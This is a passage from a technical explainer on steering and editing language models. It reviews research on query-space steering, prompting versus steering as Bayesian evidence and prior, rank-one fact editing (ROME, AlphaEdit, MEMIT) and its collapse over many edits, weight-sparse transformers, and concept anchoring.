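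Luo and colleagues first removed the part of r that lay along the main directions in which keys differ from one another. This protected the model's abilities but largely eliminated the steering effect. They then removed only the directions that separate the few tokens receiving most of the attention from the rest, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. The theory predicts a similar contrast, since protecting a few readouts restricts steering only slightly, while protecting too many leaves no direction in which to steer.

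The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column averages four tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Truthfulness | School mathematics | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 60 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 55.4 | 29.0 | 34 |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 76.8 | 14.0 | 20 |
| Vector added to the queries | 66.1 | 22.5 | 27 |
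| Vector added to the queries, with protection | 65.9 | 66.6 | 55 |

The protected vector kept almost all of the gain in truthfulness and preserved most of the model's other abilities. When the model had to retrieve a detail from 16,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 88.2% with the protected vector and 72.6% with the plain query vector.

The unprotected methods probably did more damage than they would in careful use, because Luo and colleagues steered at every layer and chose the strength that gave the best steering score, regardless of its effect on other abilities. Much of this damage was avoidable, though. LoRA also did considerable damage, so fine-tuning is not automatically the safer choice. The experiment did not include prompting.

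### Prompts as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain prompting and steering with one formula. They treat the model as if it were estimating whether a concept c, such as a particular persona, applies to the current text x. By Bayes' rule, the odds of c against its opposite c′ satisfy

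log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right depends on the concept's prior probability, before the model has read anything, and the other term is the evidence in the prompt. In this account, examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering changes the prior by an amount proportional to the steering strength, whatever the prompt contains. N examples contribute an amount of evidence proportional to N^(1−a), where a is a constant fitted to the model's behaviour, so each example adds less than the one before.

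The contributions of steering and prompting add up in log odds, so their effect on behaviour can be abrupt. Suppose a persona has a prior probability of 1%, or log odds of about −4.6. A steering push that adds 2.3 raises the probability to only 9%. Examples in the prompt that add another 2.3 raise it to 50%, and 2.3 more raises it to 91%. The same push can therefore have a small effect with one prompt and a large effect with another, even without interference from other concepts.

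Bigelow and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 example answers that fitted the persona, then asked whether it would make various statements while steering it at different strengths. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

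The account suggests using a prompt when a few words or examples supply enough evidence. Steering should help more when the prior is so low that a prompt would need dozens of examples, as with personas that training has suppressed. Because the effects of prompting and steering add up, a prompt could also reduce the steering strength needed, and therefore the damage that strong steering causes.

The formula covers only a concept and its opposite and was tested on yes-or-no questions, so it can't predict how steering affects a third concept. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that the model could imitate almost perfectly with enough examples, so their test doesn't cover concepts that are hard to convey in a prompt.

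### Removing a concept from a classifier

Prompting is not always possible. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using a language model's activations on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. The classifier cannot be prompted to ignore gender, and fine-tuning on the same data would reinforce the same shortcut.

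SHIFT uses a sparse autoencoder to find the latents that most affect a classifier's decisions. A person inspects them and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task, such as latents for gendered words. The method doesn't need balanced training data or a search for the best steering strength, but it does need latents that a person can interpret.

Marks and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where the classifier did worst. Removing the chosen latents raised this accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0% with activations from Pythia-70M, and from 18.2% to 50.0% with activations from Gemma-2-2B. Removing random latents as a control made almost no difference, so the improvement came from choosing the right latents.

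In the larger model, however, the classifier still did no better than chance on its worst group. Information about gender may have remained in other latents through absorption, or the removed latents may also have carried information about profession. Even so, the person choosing the latents didn't need examples of male nurses or female professors, which would have been necessary to correct the shortcut by ordinary retraining.

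## Experiments on the weights: editing facts and training for separate concepts

Editing a model's weights tests the associative-memory account more directly than steering does, because the account predicts how much changing one association should disturb the others. If overlap between concepts causes this disturbance, models trained to represent concepts separately should be easier to edit.

### The least disturbing edit

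In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues worked out how to change one association in a matrix while disturbing the others as little as possible. They applied this edit to image generators, for example to make trees grow from church towers. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used the same edit in ROME, a method for changing facts in language models. ROME alters W_out in one feed-forward layer, using the layer's neuron activations at the last token of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" as the key.

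Suppose W stores many key-value pairs with the smallest possible total squared error, and we want the key k\* to return a new value v\*. The change Δ to W must satisfy Δk\* = δ, where δ = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the current one. Since W is already at the minimum, Δ increases the error by exactly the sum of |Δk_j|² over all stored keys. The change that adds the least error is therefore the one that minimises the total squared movement of the stored outputs.

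Each row r of Δ adds rᵀCr to this sum, where C is the sum of the outer products k_j k_jᵀ. The row also has to give the right entry of δ when multiplied by k\*. At the constrained minimum, Cr is proportional to k\*, so r is proportional to C⁻¹k\*. Scaling every row to meet its constraint gives

Δ = δ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This is a single outer product, hence the name rank-one edit. The output for any other key k_j moves by

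Δk_j = p_j δ, where p_j = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k_j / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every other output therefore moves along the same line as the edited one, by a fraction p_j of the edit. If the keys are uncorrelated, equally spread in all directions and of length 1, p_j is the inner product of the edited key and the other output's key. In that case, if we change the Eiffel Tower's stored location from Paris to Rome, a building whose key has an inner product of 0.2 with the Eiffel Tower's key receives 20% of the same change.

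When the keys are correlated, C⁻¹ shifts the disturbance away from common keys. Suppose there are two dimensions, and the keys' average squared size is nine times as large along the first as along the second. If k\* is (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.71. But the edit changes the output for (1, 0) by only 14% as much as the output for k\*, and the output for (0, 1) by 127% as much. So although the edit minimizes the total disturbance, it can change the output for an unusual key more than the output for the key we meant to edit.

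The disturbances from separate edits also accumulate. Suppose we make 1,000 independent edits of equal size, and each edit's key overlaps with a given other key by about 0.03, positive or negative. The disturbances partly cancel and add up to about 0.03 × √1,000, or 0.95 times the size of one edit. Like the crosstalk in the memory with 10,000 pairs, this total hardly affects which token scores highest, because it is spread over 1,000 output dimensions and its component along any one direction is only about 0.03.

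If all 1,000 edits instead pushed the output the same way, the total would be 0.03 × 1,000, or 30 times the size of one edit. Random overlap alone would probably take much longer than a few hundred edits to make a model fail, so if a model fails that early, we should suspect that the edits are too large or reinforce each other.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME's developers chose which layers to edit with causal tracing. This method first adds noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. For a prompt about the city of the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations at a few layers. If restoring them brings the answer back, those layers seem to carry the fact.

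*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best place to edit. Each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly was edited at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts that tracing located there were no easier to edit, and the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

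ROME achieved at least 96% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, even for facts that seemed to be stored in other layers. This is probably because all layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong new contribution at one layer can outweigh the old answer from another. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old association is gone, or that the model stored it in the edited layer.

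Standard tests also make edited models look more capable than they are. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests supply the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one, and stop the model at the correct length. When six editing methods were used to correct real errors of Llama-2-7b-chat and the model wrote its answers without this help, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME reached 58.5%, and a simple form of fine-tuning reached 61.1%.

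A single edit had only minor effects on unrelated questions, so crosstalk doesn't explain these low scores. Many edited models gave the right answer and then continued with something false. After 1,000 edits in sequence, though, the average success rate fell to about 10%. *WikiBigEdit* (2025), which used real changes to facts, reports that ROME and a successor called MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits.

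### How much real keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, argue that superposition is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail. They selected 128 facts that 11 language models all knew and calculated p for every pair of subjects in every layer. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were clearly nonzero. Within a model family, larger models generally had values closer to zero.

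The formula also predicts that early edits degrade more than recent ones, because more edits come after them. *HiEdit* (2026) describes this pattern in a few examples from sequences of up to 20,000 edits. Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer recall them.

These results show that keys overlap and that repeated editing does damage, but not that the overlaps are large enough to cause the damage. Hu and colleagues write that the interference grows linearly with the number of edits. That would require the individual disturbances to point in a common direction, but the average overlap they measured was about zero. If the edits are otherwise unrelated, their disturbances should partly cancel, as in the calculation with 1,000 edits.

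Their most striking examples also have a simpler explanation, which is that the paired subjects end in the same letters. In GPT-J's first layer, p is 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit that made Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would also make Bukovsky one. It is also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. All seven pairs with this value have matching endings, and the next highest value is 0.13.

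The key comes from the subject's last token, and GPT-J's first feed-forward layer receives that token before attention has added any context. If two subjects' names end in the same token, they have the same key at that layer, however wide it is. This is a good reason not to edit the first layer, but it isn't evidence that the layer has too few dimensions.

### Edits confined to unused directions

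If overlap with other keys is the problem, an edit could be restricted to directions in which those keys have practically no component. *AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2024) finds these directions for a sample of keys to preserve. It then projects every update onto them, so multiplying the update by any preserved key gives practically zero. This is similar to protecting a short list of readouts from a steering vector, except that the protected vectors here are the matrix's inputs.

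This protection has the same two drawbacks as in steering. The update has to be longer, so keys missing from the preserved sample may move further than before. The free directions can also run out. If there are 3,000, then after 3,000 edits with independent keys, the method can't add another without disturbing a preserved fact or an earlier edit.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the original results and then continued to 10,000 edits, using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false changes to facts. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Random guessing would score 50%.

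| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

All four models fell to the level of guessing by 5,000 edits. The drop is consistent with the free directions running out, but GPT-J's near-complete recovery by 10,000 edits would not be. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

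Even 2,000 edits had side effects. On questions about similar subjects, the share of correct answers fell from 89.5% to 69.0% in Llama 3 8B and from 83.4% to 75.7% in GPT-J, but only from 84.0% to 80.0% in Qwen2.5-3B. These declines don't contradict the theory, because the guarantee covers only the sampled keys. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, which a comparison of two probabilities can't detect. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the code that generated the text, but correcting it restored coherent text only in the unedited models.

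AlphaEdit largely failed on Gemma 2 2B, where the new answer beat the old one only 45.3% of the time. This model normalises a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the edit may not produce the intended change. A failure of this kind would occur even if no keys overlapped.

Results for AlphaEdit also differ greatly between papers. On ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions, *MEMOIR* (2025) reports a 2% success rate after 7,000 edits to Llama 3, while *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.6% after 10,000. With differences this large, a failure in one experiment is weak evidence about the limits of editing in general.

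### Why models collapse after many edits

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cause of collapse. Any matrix is a sum of outer products whose input vectors are at right angles to each other, as are their output vectors. Zhang and colleagues ranked these components by size and found that a random change lowered scores on general language tests far more when it affected the input vectors of the largest components. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, those input vectors were almost at right angles to the original ones, and the model had collapsed.

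They then removed the part of every update that read from or wrote to the largest components. After 10,000 edits on ZsRE, this raised MEMIT's success rate in Llama 3 from 0.08% to 83.5%. Across the methods they tested, models edited this way kept an average of 86% of their performance on general language tests. This is strong evidence that much of the damage is avoidable and that an edit's effect on the matrix's main directions matters a lot.

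The size of the updates is also a problem. In one GPT-J layer, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the length of the weight matrix, treated as one long vector, from 106 to 20,947. With protection, it reached only 163. Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits, the unprotected length grew 3.7-fold. Edits of equal size would have increased it about 2.2-fold (√5) if they were independent and fivefold if they were perfectly aligned, so the edits must have grown larger, reinforced each other, or both.

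Overlap could start this growth. The size of an edit depends on the gap between the desired value and the current output. If earlier edits have pushed that output away from its original value, the gap may be wider, so the next edit has to be larger and causes more crosstalk. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) also attribute degradation to growing weights, as well as to overfitting to the edited facts. They made 10,000 edits without losing performance on other tasks by stopping each edit's optimisation early and limiting the growth of the weights.

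In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that calculate how a layer's output should change for each new fact, subtract the running average of these changes over all edits so far, and rescale the result. The subtraction removes the part that edits have in common, which could otherwise grow in proportion to the number of edits. In GPT-J, successive updates stayed almost at right angles to each other.

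StableEdit refines the method introduced in *UltraEdit* (2025). In its developers' tests, it scored 72.4% on the edited facts after 500,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 24.9% before editing. *UltraEdit* reports a sequence of 2 million edits. Late edits also worked better when other edits preceded them. Accumulating crosstalk would make them work worse, but the early edits may help by making the running averages more accurate.

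Two details make these results harder to interpret. Without normalisation, the score in Mistral 7B was 39.13%, almost exactly the unedited model's 39.14%. The edits had failed to take effect, so this test doesn't show that normalisation prevents crosstalk. In Llama 3, accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.9% to 53.8% after 500,000 edits. The model may have learned how to answer this type of question, which is useful, but the edits still affected more than the facts they targeted.

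It is also unclear whether editing is better than ordinary training. *WikiBigEdit* found that repeated LoRA fine-tuning, especially when combined with merging the trained weights, matched or outperformed the editing methods it tested. But on the same dataset, Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline reached 13.0% in Llama 3 after 17,000 edits, compared with 81.2% for StableEdit. The result depends on how carefully each group sets up its fine-tuning.

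The editing experiments support the formula for crosstalk but not the conclusion that superposition makes repeated edits hopeless. The successful methods still edit shared weights, but they keep working through more edits because they control the size and direction of their updates. They also have an advantage over concept steering, because a fact has a fairly specific key, while a concept such as French text has to affect a vast number of different inputs.

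### Training with mostly zero weights

Another way to test whether overlap is to blame is to train a model with less of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

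To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and other coordinates that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text.

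The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the answer.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but increases the model's loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and lower loss, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

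Circuit size measures how easy a model is to understand, not how precisely we can control it. Gao and colleagues also fixed the parts of a circuit at their average activations. This severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the model was using those parts. But we can't infer from this damage how much other behaviour would survive.

The quotation circuit suggests that some side effects would remain. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. Some parts of the circuits also responded to other things in ordinary code. Switching off a whole component could therefore affect more than quotation marks, though it would disrupt far fewer connections than in a dense model.

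Understanding a circuit let researchers make one precise prediction. To decide whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two, a model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A longer list should dilute this average, and the full model did start to choose the wrong ending as lists grew longer. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the researchers changed the model's behaviour by changing its input, not its weights.

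The experiment also can't isolate the effect of superposition. Sparse weights discourage both superposition and rotations, which Shi and colleagues treat as distinct, so some of the 16-fold reduction may come from aligning features with coordinates. Such alignment would make a model easier to read, but no easier to steer for someone who already knew the features' directions.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Preliminary results suggest that a sparse model can help explain a dense one without replacing it.

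### Giving one concept its own axis

Sparse concept anchoring, a technique from 2026, trains a model to put one chosen concept on one chosen axis, without constraining how it arranges everything else. The experimenters tried it on a small transformer with 64 dimensions that learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". They wanted red to lie along the first coordinate.

The training loss had two added terms. One pulled activations towards the first axis when an equation was labelled "red". The other pushed all activations away from that axis, to keep unrelated colours off it. The labels were deliberately poor. They applied to whole equations instead of single words, covered only about 0.12% of the training lines, and sometimes marked colours that were only close to red.

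With the first term alone, the other colours moved towards the axis along with red. The second term largely corrected this, but in equations that began with red, the activations at every position, including the plus sign, still pointed along the axis. The experimenters then concentrated the pull on whichever positions were already closest to the axis. After this change, the alignment was mostly at the word "red". Reddish colours were partly aligned with the axis, and other colours were hardly more aligned than in an ordinary model. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the ordinary model's.

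So far this shows only where the concept is. The experimenters had not yet removed or strengthened red in the transformer, although they had tried this in simpler networks. They expected removing the axis to ruin equations containing red and leave the others intact. Orange would be an informative test because it lies partly on the same axis. If removing red also damages orange, the cause will be the relationship between the two colours, since the model has plenty of room to separate them.

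Anchoring can't give every concept its own axis, but someone who wants to control only a handful could reserve a few dimensions for them, which would make the other features overlap slightly more. They would have to choose the concepts before or during training, so anchoring can't help with a concept that becomes important only afterward.
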